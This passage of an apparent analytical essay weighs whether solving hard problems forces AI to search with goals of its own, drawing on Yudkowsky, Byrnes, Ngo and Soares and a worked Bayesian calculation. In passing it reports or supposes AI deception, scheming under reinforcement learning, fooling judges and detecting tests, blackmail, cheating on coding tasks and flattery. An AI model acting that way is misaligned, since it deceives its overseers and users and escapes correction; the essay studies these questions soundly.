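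A model that only recombines stored plans can't go far beyond problems whose parts people have already solved. A model that has learned to plan wouldn't have that limit, but it would search for plans itself, as pessimists expected. The critics' best hope would then be that a model also learns from people how to restrain its plans. For example, deleting the comparison with the till would silence the café's alarm at once. Few programmers would do that, so a model that imitates them will rarely do it either, even if it plans well enough to find that option.

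### From predicting people to copying them

Yudkowsky touched on the reply in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo. They were discussing whether a limited AI could do something drastic enough to protect the world from more dangerous ones, and he raised the idea that it might do this just by predicting text. He objected that this meant getting fully general abilities out of text about "agentic" reasoning, and that it wouldn't help. He didn't elaborate, but a model that could fully predict such reasoning would presumably need the deeper skill he thought hard problems require, and would therefore be dangerous too.

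His 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explains why predicting text might be so demanding. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Someone who writes the line "2021, 43, 47" can pick 43 and 47 and multiply them, but a model that has seen only 2021 has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist records the results of an experiment after running it, but a model has to predict them without running anything. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make, and who can play him accurately without being equally prone to error. Because predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, he would be surprised if models ended up thinking as people do.

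One commenter fairly objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, while its conclusion is about what the trained model is. A model can get a good average score without ever factoring a large number, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't manage it. His examples show that training never stops rewarding better prediction, but they don't show how the model will make its predictions.

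In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that Yudkowsky has misunderstood how language models predict. When people predict what someone else will do, they still have to decide what to do themselves. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how he will get it, but you join the queue only if you want some too. A model learns in pretraining to expect a certain token next, and then writes that token without a separate decision to act. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, and says that nothing like it happens in brains. He thinks Yudkowsky imagines an actress behind the text because Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind. On Byrnes's account, the model has no separate wish to imitate anyone, and human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour it copies.

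Byrnes and Yudkowsky disagree less about planning than about motives. If Yudkowsky is right that predicting a planner can require planning, the model's plans might still serve the purposes of the person it imitates, as Byrnes expects. Byrnes also admits that models imitate people imperfectly. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, and models sometimes generalise in ways no person would, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. Nor does he think that models only repeat stored phrases. In a 2026 comment, he wrote that what they do when answering clearly captures deep as well as wide understanding.

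### What models learn from text that shows its working

Most mathematical writing leaves out failed attempts. If models can learn planning from people, the rare passages that record a search should be especially valuable, even when the search fails. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested something close to this with the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. There are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers two at a time until one is left, so a program can try them all, but a person needs some method.

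The researchers gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both started out poor at the game, but by the end Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Another model labelled four habits in their answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four much more often than Llama before the reinforcement learning began. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed more of these habits than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

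Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone was not enough. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as those that reached correct ones.

This last result is difficult to explain if models learn only finished plans, because a wrong solution doesn't contain a working plan for them to learn. Llama must have learned a way of working from the examples, though it may not have been real planning at first. Before the reinforcement learning, Llama may have imitated only the outward form of a search, writing "let's verify this" without verifying anything. Attempts in which the phrase led to a real check would have succeeded more often, so the reward would have reinforced the checking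 as well as the phrase.

The researchers also looked for the habits in 200,000 pretraining documents from two large collections of mathematical writing, and found that checking and backtracking were rare. They selected documents that did contain the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the resulting 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. After reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen, while a version trained on as many tokens without the habits improved little. So a model can learn to search from fairly few written examples of people searching.

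In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they seldom did, and more often showed how to do the same kind of calculation, in formulas or code. This is evidence that the model wasn't just retrieving stored answers to the mathematical problems. But a method for doing a calculation, such as finding a slope, is itself a finished plan, so the result doesn't show whether a model can search for a method when it doesn't already have one.

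Later work found these habits to be so common that they are harder to use as evidence. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) applied the same categories to 480 answers to competition problems, starting from a model that already produced written reasoning, and reports that backtracking appeared in every answer. A labelling model also has only the text to work from, so it would count the false start about time zones in the café example whether or not the model that wrote the answer had compared anything with the records.

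Reward can also change the habits it strengthens. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it left these out and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still searching, but less like a person explaining a puzzle. The change is harmless in a number game, but it is a small example of the process that worries Byrnes, in which training for results gradually replaces what a model learned from people.

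### Byrnes's two sources of competence

Byrnes set out the reply most fully in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He starts from an AI that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. Such an AI can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

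One is consequentialism, in which an AI searches for ways to achieve its goals. Byrnes argues that such an AI is ruthless by default because it will use any means that works. If its goal is for a person to be happy, it might forcibly drug them. If its training punishes lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

The other is imitative learning, in which an AI acquires behaviour by learning to predict what people wrote rather than from rewards for results. On this view, language models are mostly not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't either.

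He then argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whichever way it arrives. If language models continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence through consequentialism. If developers do get language models to superintelligence, they will have done it by adding consequentialism. Byrnes expects the first outcome but thinks the danger is much the same either way.

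A commenter asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two explanations. Byrnes acknowledged that conventional programming can do impressive things too, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He said that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a good reason to think nobody is close to a third method, but a weak reason to think none exists.

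A more serious problem is that his two explanations can overlap. A model that has learned to plan by imitating programmers is consequentialist, because it selects actions for their predicted results, but it is also imitative, because it selects them the way programmers do. Because of this overlap, several commenters hoped that further training might turn language models into powerful planners whose goals remained human-like, since their planning had grown out of imitation.

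### Whether borrowed restraint would last

One commenter was moderately optimistic about AIs that would make very good scientists and entrepreneurs but never do anything very dangerous. The commenter gave better than even odds that character training, which developers already use to teach models traits such as honesty, would keep such AIs decent while they continued to learn. People take on a new aim because it fits their values, get better at pursuing it, and often notice when it starts to conflict with those values. An AI could check its own conduct in the same way, and developers could keep mixing character training into whatever else it learns.

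Byrnes doubts that this would survive open-ended learning, the kind that took humanity from the Stone Age to modern science, with each new field building on the last. An AI would have to change its weights repeatedly, because in his view a model can't properly understand whole new fields that exist only in its prompt. No human text about the new fields would exist, so the AI would have to learn from its own ideas, and something would have to select which ones to keep. If the AI kept whatever seemed right, its errors would build up and make it less capable. A selection process that worked would have to test ideas against results, and the longer it ran, the less would remain of what the AI learned in pretraining, including the restraint.

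Suppose, to use invented numbers, that restraint learned from people guides all of an AI's behaviour at first, and that each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever guides it with habits selected for results. After 50 rounds, about 8% of the original restraint would remain. But if a fifth of each round consisted of character training that worked, restraint's share would never fall below 20%. Dispositions don't really come in percentages, and 20% might not be enough. Still, the example shows that dilution alone doesn't prove Byrnes's conclusion, which also requires character training to lose its effect.

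In support of this, Byrnes argues that training a model to describe itself as honest makes it more honest only because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" went on to lie, the same training would make the model lie. This link may weaken as an AI's weights move away from their pretrained state. Developers could use a separate model with fixed weights to judge the AI's character, but Byrnes thinks that an AI under strong pressure to satisfy a fixed judge would learn to fool it, and that weak pressure would eventually fail to pull the AI back.

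This argument is plausible for an AI that runs unsupervised for a very long time, but developers can inspect and correct an AI along the way. Another commenter pointed out that people who exploited their friends whenever they could get away with it would soon have few friends, and that developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replied that keeping up a pretence is easy for anyone who doesn't mind deceiving people, just as we can discuss a television programme's plot and then its actors without confusing the two. He added that models already seem able to tell when they are being tested. The later models in the British government's replays did suspect tests more often.

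Byrnes doesn't think that planning inevitably leads to ruthlessness. He believes that people are consequentialist enough to have built a civilisation, and that the social instincts evolution gave them keep most of them from being ruthless. He thinks there is probably a way to give AI something similar, and he is trying to find it. His pessimism is limited to the methods developers have now.

### Learning a subject that nobody has written about

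Some commenters questioned the limit that Byrnes places on imitation. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people could invent things too. One commenter argued that if language models can't, it is because they imitate people badly rather than because imitation is limited.

Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He thinks a model can imitate Joe before that month and Joe after it, but not the process by which Joe changes. A model that read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory would learn the subject and all the usual misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of a subject that doesn't exist yet. To test this, he imagines shutting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world for thousands of years. He believes that language models as we know them could not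 develop science and technology there, as people in the same position did without any outside help.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a follow-up post, Byrnes proposed training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. The model would then get linear algebra textbooks in its prompt, along with difficult questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. A student who works through the book for weeks changes her brain as she goes, so a sentence that baffled her at first may make sense later. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the whole book afresh each time it produces a token. Having the model write notes to itself, a common suggestion, would only add more text that it has to make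 sense of in the same way.

Another participant answered that notes can do more than this. Anything the model writes goes back into the network's lowest layer, so a model could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation especially suited to itself, and build on it in later passes. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to detect when one isn't helping. Byrnes replied that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that no explanation could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass to a model that had never encountered a matrix.

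Nobody has run the experiment, and other evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that models that wrote down their steps could solve much longer path-finding problems than models that didn't, but each step was simple. Talkie, which was trained only on text published before 1931, could write very short Python programs after seeing examples. It learned a little from the prompt about something absent from its training, but far less than a whole field.

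The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder for Byrnes to explain. It took 41 days and built on results that didn't exist when the work began. Unless Anthropic retrained Claude during that time, Claude must have relied on its prompt, notes and files for those results. Byrnes could reply that the underlying concepts, such as theta lifts, were already in the literature, since he thinks models struggle most when new concepts have to build on other new concepts.

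AI companies may be able to avoid the problem. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning would turn out to be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* more modestly predicts that longer prompts and better notes will make something like continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tends to treat whatever is in its notes as important, and brings up a note about apples in unrelated conversations. Notes like these are useful for remembering a project, but they fall far short of the open-ended learning that Byrnes has in mind.

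An AI may not need that kind of learning to become dangerous. The participant who defended notes also pointed out that AI research already has well-developed concepts, and that many improvements need little else. A model limited to existing ideas might therefore be able to automate most of that research. Byrnes told Shapira that he leaned towards thinking models could take over the world only if they could develop new fields, but that he had no strong opinion.

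### Does the reply rescue the claim or postpone the danger?

If models work from stored plans that people found by searching, it could still be true that solving a hard problem requires search somewhere. But the argument for danger requires the system that solves the problem to do the searching itself. Companies could then safely use imitative models on any problem that recombined human plans can solve, and we would need something more dangerous only for the rest. The recent proofs suggest either that recombined human plans can solve a very large range of problems or that stored plans don't explain how the models solve them.

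If models have learned to plan, pessimists were right that the solver searches. But their next step, that people become obstacles, follows only if the search ranks plans solely by how well they achieve the outcome. A model that plans like a decent programmer also considers whether a plan is honest, so it would rank deleting the café's alarm below repairing the fault. This kind of search doesn't lead to danger unless later training removes that restraint.

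Byrnes accepts much of this. He thinks today's language models are basically safe as far as human extinction is concerned. His warning is about later systems, and it assumes that developers will want AI that can go far beyond human knowledge without help, that consequentialism is the only way to build it, and that nobody will have found a way to make it kind. The success of present models is weak evidence about any of these assumptions, so he answers the critics by placing the danger in systems that don't exist yet.

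A forecast like this is hard to test, but Byrnes told a commenter which results could confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model remained benign after so much of this training that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable as any language. He might also be confused if benign models found solutions that their base models had, say, a one in 10^100 chance of finding, even with the cleverest sampling. Testing for this last result would require a task that nobody can divide into separately checkable steps, since a base model could otherwise reach the solution one step at a time.

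Developers can already measure part of what he predicts. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models more competent but also makes them scheme more, and he asks whether the added scheming could ever fall to zero. In the British government's tests, Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than its predecessor, Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.1 had at least as much of this training, which outsiders can't check, then the training now adds much less scheming. But the result would be the same if the model suspected a test and had only learned not to get caught.

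One of the optimists in the comments thought harmless language models could help make later, more dangerous systems safe. Byrnes said he would welcome this but didn't expect it to happen by itself. He pointed out that plenty of people could already do such work, yet perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making these systems powerful than into making them safe. He saw no reason for that to change if language models did the research.

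## How far the evidence should move a belief in the claim

Byrnes listed the results that would confuse him, which gave other people a way to check his view. An observation counts against a claim only as far as the claim made that observation unlikely. A dry day should lower our trust in a forecaster a little if she gave a 90% chance of rain, but hardly at all if she gave 50%. So language models' success should weaken belief in the necessity claim only as far as it should have surprised the people who held that claim.

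### An illustrative calculation

How far the evidence should move a belief depends on the version of the claim: (a) the solver must search and will have its own goals, (b) search must happen somewhere, or (c) only open-ended action requires search. Because (a) includes most of (b), each letter here stands for the hypothesis that its version is the strongest one that is true.

Suppose a reader initially gives 40% to (a) and 30% each to (b) and (c). Models have since produced research-level solutions with little sign of goals that carry over between tasks. The reader thinks this had a 10% chance of happening if (a) is true, and a 60% chance if (b) or (c) is true. These numbers are invented.

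Of 1,000 possible worlds, (a) is true in 400, and the observation occurs in 40 of those. In another 300 worlds (b) is true, and the observation occurs in 180 of those. The numbers for (c) are the same as for (b). The observation therefore occurs in 400 worlds in total, and (a) is true in only 40 of them, or 10%.

| Version | Before | Likelihood of the observation | Afterwards | Afterwards, if (a) gets a likelihood of 0.5 |
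|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The solver searches and has its own goals | 40% | 0.1 | 10% | 36% |
| (b) Search happens somewhere | 30% | 0.6 | 45% | 32% |
| (c) Only open-ended action requires search | 30% | 0.6 | 45% | 32% |

The observation doesn't favor (b) over (c) or the reverse, because it was equally likely under both. That likelihood is below 1 because models might carry goals between tasks for some other reason. Christiano, for example, expects reward to produce lasting wants even if hard problems don't require them. The table also leaves out the possibility that no version of the claim is true. If the observation were just as likely in that case as under (b) and (c), the probability that no version is true would rise by the same factor as theirs.

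The last column shows a defender of (a) who thinks the observation was as likely as not if (a) is true. This person moves only from 40% to 36%. The evidence and the arithmetic are the same, so the disagreement is about what (a) led people to expect.

### Two ways to defend 0.5

The defender could say, for example, that the problems may not have been hard enough. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that they fell below the level of difficulty where (a) applies. Suppose the defender also thinks that a model solving problems below that level would show no lasting goals 90% of the time, and a model solving problems above it 10% of the time. The overall likelihood of seeing no lasting goals is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

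The other way is to doubt the tests. If researchers would notice a carried-over goal only half the time, they have a 0.5 chance of seeing none even if every model has one. This doubt is reasonable for now, because the replays of the July attack never changed the agent's task. Better experiments would remove it, and a defender who relies on it should want someone to run them.

Whichever defence they choose, they must apply the same figure to both possible findings. If models had shown clear signs of lasting goals, the reader with 0.1 would have moved (a) from 40% to 60%, while the defender with 0.5 would have moved it only to 45%. Someone who thinks the absence of such signs hardly counts against (a) must therefore accept that their presence would hardly have counted in its favour.

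Pessimists don't always accept this. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by three founders of an AI company (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), discusses six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as just what their theory of alien drives predicts, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery by ChatGPT. If these cases are good evidence for the theory, the absence of such behaviour where the theory led people to expect it must be evidence against it.

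Small losses can also add up. With likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.6, each new success multiplies the odds on (a) by five sixths. Ten independent successes would lower it from 40% to just under 10%, about where the single observation leaves the reader who chose 0.1. In an online exchange about GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, one defender of Yudkowsky's outlook admitted to being unsure how far language models could go, and so losing a little credit each day to people who had more definitely predicted the next small step. The defender also said it would be a surprise if tools like Copilot improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves. That forecast is useful because it specifies an achievement that would count as evidence.

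### What Yudkowsky said in advance

AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all now exist. In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his model of intelligence ruled out such AIs. Yudkowsky answered that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out", and added that he wouldn't know how to build one without killing everybody.

A view that rules out very little can still make risky predictions. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain hasn't ruled out a dry day, but she loses credibility if the day is dry. Her forecast can be scored because she gave a number, but Yudkowsky mostly avoided numbers. He told Ngo that an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that he was more concerned about the level of Einstein. Claude is much closer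 to Einstein's level in number theory, and its training covered far more than mathematics, so its success without causing harm should have surprised him somewhat. But "more concerned" could mean a 5% risk or a 95% risk, so nobody can say how much credibility he should lose.

He doubted more strongly that adding layers alone would lead to "GPT-6 which is a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In 2023 he said publicly that GPT-4 had got further than he thought the method would go, and that he no longer knew where it would stop. That was a proper response to a failed expectation, but he also told an interviewer that his model of intelligence itself had changed "very little".

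The two answers can be consistent. His forecast combined the belief that general ability requires a deeper skill with the belief that more layers wouldn't produce that skill. GPT-4 counted against the combination, but he could give up the belief about layers and keep the one about skill. He would then have to expect the deeper skill, and the agency that comes with it, to appear in language models as they improve. MIRI's later prediction about long tasks and goal-oriented behaviour follows naturally from this. OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6, but it doesn't settle the original forecast because developers of recent models have added much more than layers, including a great deal of reinforcement learning.

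In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky made an advance prediction close to (a). He said that if developers train "a large blob of layers" until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to value some outcomes more than others and treat some paths to them as more likely. It will then roughly multiply value by likelihood to divide its resources between conflicting plans. Suppose an agent has one hour left and two conflicting plans. One has a 50% chance of an outcome the agent values at 10, and the other has a 20% chance of an outcome it values at 20. The products are 5 and 4, so the agent should spend the hour on the first plan.

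The condition in this prediction has come true, since models with many layers solve lots of novel problems. To check the rest, researchers could give a model many such choices and see whether one set of values and probabilities explains them all. Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish (a), because Yudkowsky didn't say that the values must last from one task to the next, and a model that took new values from every prompt would also fit.

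In a later logged conversation with Yudkowsky about a summary of the Ngo debate that he had written, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah identified a difference that is easier to check. Shah expected the models' shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they produced the plans that worried Yudkowsky, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Events up to 2023 favoured Shah's view. Yudkowsky said that year that GPT-4 had stayed in a strange, near-human range for longer than he had pictured.

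### Whether the theory owed anyone a prediction

Ngo thought it strange that a theory with such strong implications for future AI had no record of successful predictions about things people could already check. Yudkowsky answered that the theory explained familiar facts, such as that people who want money will look for a way around a new regulation that stops them from making it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Everybody knew that already, he said, but without evolution, people might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills.

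He also said that natural selection and human beings were the only two large examples of general optimisation to learn from. He said he would love to have detailed experimental confirmation, but implied that this was unrealistic.

Shah and Yudkowsky's log reproduces an exchange in which Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. He said that nobody expects probability theory to lead astronomers to a planet, as Newton's theory of gravity led them to Neptune. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the idea was clear enough to predict anything. To him, hearing Yudkowsky call something a prediction of the theory felt like hearing the investor George Soros call it a prediction of Soros's theory of reflexivity. He said new predictions would help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

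Yudkowsky is right that it would make no sense to test multiplication against language models, but the necessity claim is about what kind of machine training will produce, which is an empirical question, like whether Neptune exists. He came close to agreeing when he wrote that Ngo should ask how we know the real thing resembles the abstraction. Language models are a third large example to use in answering that question, after evolution and people, and researchers can inspect their internals and rerun them in ways they can't with the other two.

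### What would have changed Soares's mind

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares said he would feel "extreme surprise" if an AI mastered long tasks without stronger wants. He was talking about behaviour within a task, whereas our observation concerns goals that last from one task to the next. So although "extreme surprise" sounds like a likelihood of 0.1 or less, he isn't committed to that figure for our observation.

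Christiano pressed Soares to name a task that requires wanting, and asked, "At what point would you update, if ever?" He expected Soares to name something like going to the moon, and to still be writing the same kind of post after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

People on both sides tried to be more specific. One commenter thought that an AI that sped up research tenfold on its own would surely have wants at least as strong as a person's. Another didn't expect an AI to trade reliably on its own behalf until it wanted the things it traded for. Someone also proposed training a model on text from before 1990. These answers name abilities, but Christiano needed to know what would count as having the ability without the wants. If succeeding at a task is enough to prove that an AI wants something, no result can count against the claim.

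A critic in the same discussion gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that readers preferred, at least half the time, to one picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, the critic gave an 85% chance that a model "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Somebody objected that nobody knew how to define "tool-like", so the critic suggested asking a panel of researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Such ratings would be crude, but both sides would have made predictions that could be proved wrong.

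Kokotajlo said in his defence that he had never expected language models to act much like agents. He expected more agentic AI to arrive later, before any catastrophe, and thought it was already on the way. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* similarly criticises people who assume that the case for catastrophe depends on language models. It suggests that Yudkowsky was very confident that AI would kill everyone but only moderately confident that the AI would be a language model.

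This protects the forecast of catastrophe, which can come true through any kind of AI, but not the necessity claim, which covers every system that solves hard problems. If language models solve such problems, the claim applies to them, whatever anyone expected them to become. In 2023 a defender could fairly answer that the models had weak wants because they were still bad at hard problems. That answer is much less convincing after the proofs of 2026.

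### Clarifying a claim and emptying it

Suppose a doctor says that a drug cures infections, and it fails against flu. She explains that she meant bacterial infections, because the drug works by breaking down the walls of bacteria, and viruses don't have them. This correction is fair because it follows from how the drug works, and a failure against a bacterial infection would still show that she is wrong. If she says instead that flu was the wrong sort of infection, but can't describe the right sort until she sees which patients recover, her claim no longer predicts anything.

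Some of the pessimists' qualifications pass this test easily. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his claim was about what present methods would probably produce first and that other designs were possible. He made his concession about the ABC Conjecture five years before the recent proofs, so he did not invent either qualification to escape the evidence. The concession did, however, move his view some way from (a) towards (b) or (c). For him, a likelihood of 0.5 is defensible. For someone who holds that any system able to solve problems of this difficulty must have goals of its own, 0.1 is more honest. A reader who settles on 0.25 would end up giving (a) a probability of 22%.

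The suggestion that a problem must have been easy because a model solved it can't be tested unless its supporters publish difficulty ratings for unsolved problems before a company tries its model on them.

A commenter on the second dialogue used an example from biology to show how a theory can fairly survive a failed prediction. Bacteria can often turn substance A into B and B back into A. If they use their resources efficiently, they shouldn't do both at once, because that wastes energy. If a biologist finds some that do, the theory's defender may say that the cycle must serve a purpose nobody has noticed. The biologist can then look for the purpose, and if there isn't one, that is strong evidence against the theory. Similarly, someone who says that a model must have searched to find a surprising proof has to say whether the search was in the written reasoning, the network or the software,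 and accept the result when researchers look there.

Version (b) is the hardest to keep testable. If training counts as search, every neural network depends on search, so no proof by a language model could count against (b), which is why it does so well in the table. To make it testable, its supporters have to say which searches count. They might, for example, count only searches that compared candidate solutions to the problem or to very similar ones. A model would then be evidence against (b) if it solved a problem at once, without written reasoning or repeated attempts, and had seen nothing similar in training.

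A claim can also be correct and still matter less than people thought. Yudkowsky had argued with Hanson in 2008 that AI could become far more powerful by improving itself. Companies then got powerful systems simply by using more computers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument was still correct, but that something else had happened first. Ngo said that the argument from plan search to catastrophe must therefore assume that nothing else will happen first this time. Yudkowsky agreed that it did, but asked why anyone should expect a surprise there in particular. Language models are one possible reason, because even if some problems require an AI with its own goals, models without such goals might cure the diseases and do the safety research that people care about most.

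### The same test for critics

In his second conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so he was wrong. Critics can count this against his ability to forecast dates. But it isn't evidence about whether hard problems require search, because driverless taxis were about equally likely whether or not they do.

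Many successes that critics cite have the same weakness, because we would expect proofs that come from repeated sampling or from pages of rejected ideas if (b) were true. Before calling a result a counterexample, a critic has to check where any search took place, and outsiders don't have the records to do that for most published results.

Critics can also count one piece of evidence many times. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, but a single model attempted them all. If that model has no lasting goals, all 372 results reflect the same fact about it. The ten successes that lowered (a) to 10% would have to come from models different enough that one result doesn't predict the next.

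Barnett and colleagues argue that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone, though Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plots. But on that theory, weak models wouldn't plot, and very capable ones would hide it. Conversations with no sign of plotting are therefore likely whether or not the theory is true. Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings cookies to the office, which could in principle be a plot to poison everyone. We dismiss that idea because poisoners are rare; the cookies don't help us tell a poisoner from a kind coworker. If AIs are like coworkers, the comparison is a good reason to start with a low probability of hidden malice, but the two sides disagree about whether they are.

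Barnett and colleagues also say that everything on the pessimists' list is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter too. This explanation has the same fault they find in their opponents' explanation. People have done so many things that almost any misbehaviour will resemble something in history, and they don't say what AI behaviour would be evidence against human drives.

In 2021, when the best models could barely do arithmetic, Ngo said that a superhuman theorem-prover might have no real-world goals. The recent proofs support that expectation. He also said he would be less optimistic if language models couldn't reason until they had learned to act. Base models can reason without having learned to act, so he was right to take some comfort. But the models behind the famous proofs had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so by his own standard those proofs should comfort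 him less than the simpler reasoning that models could do before that training.
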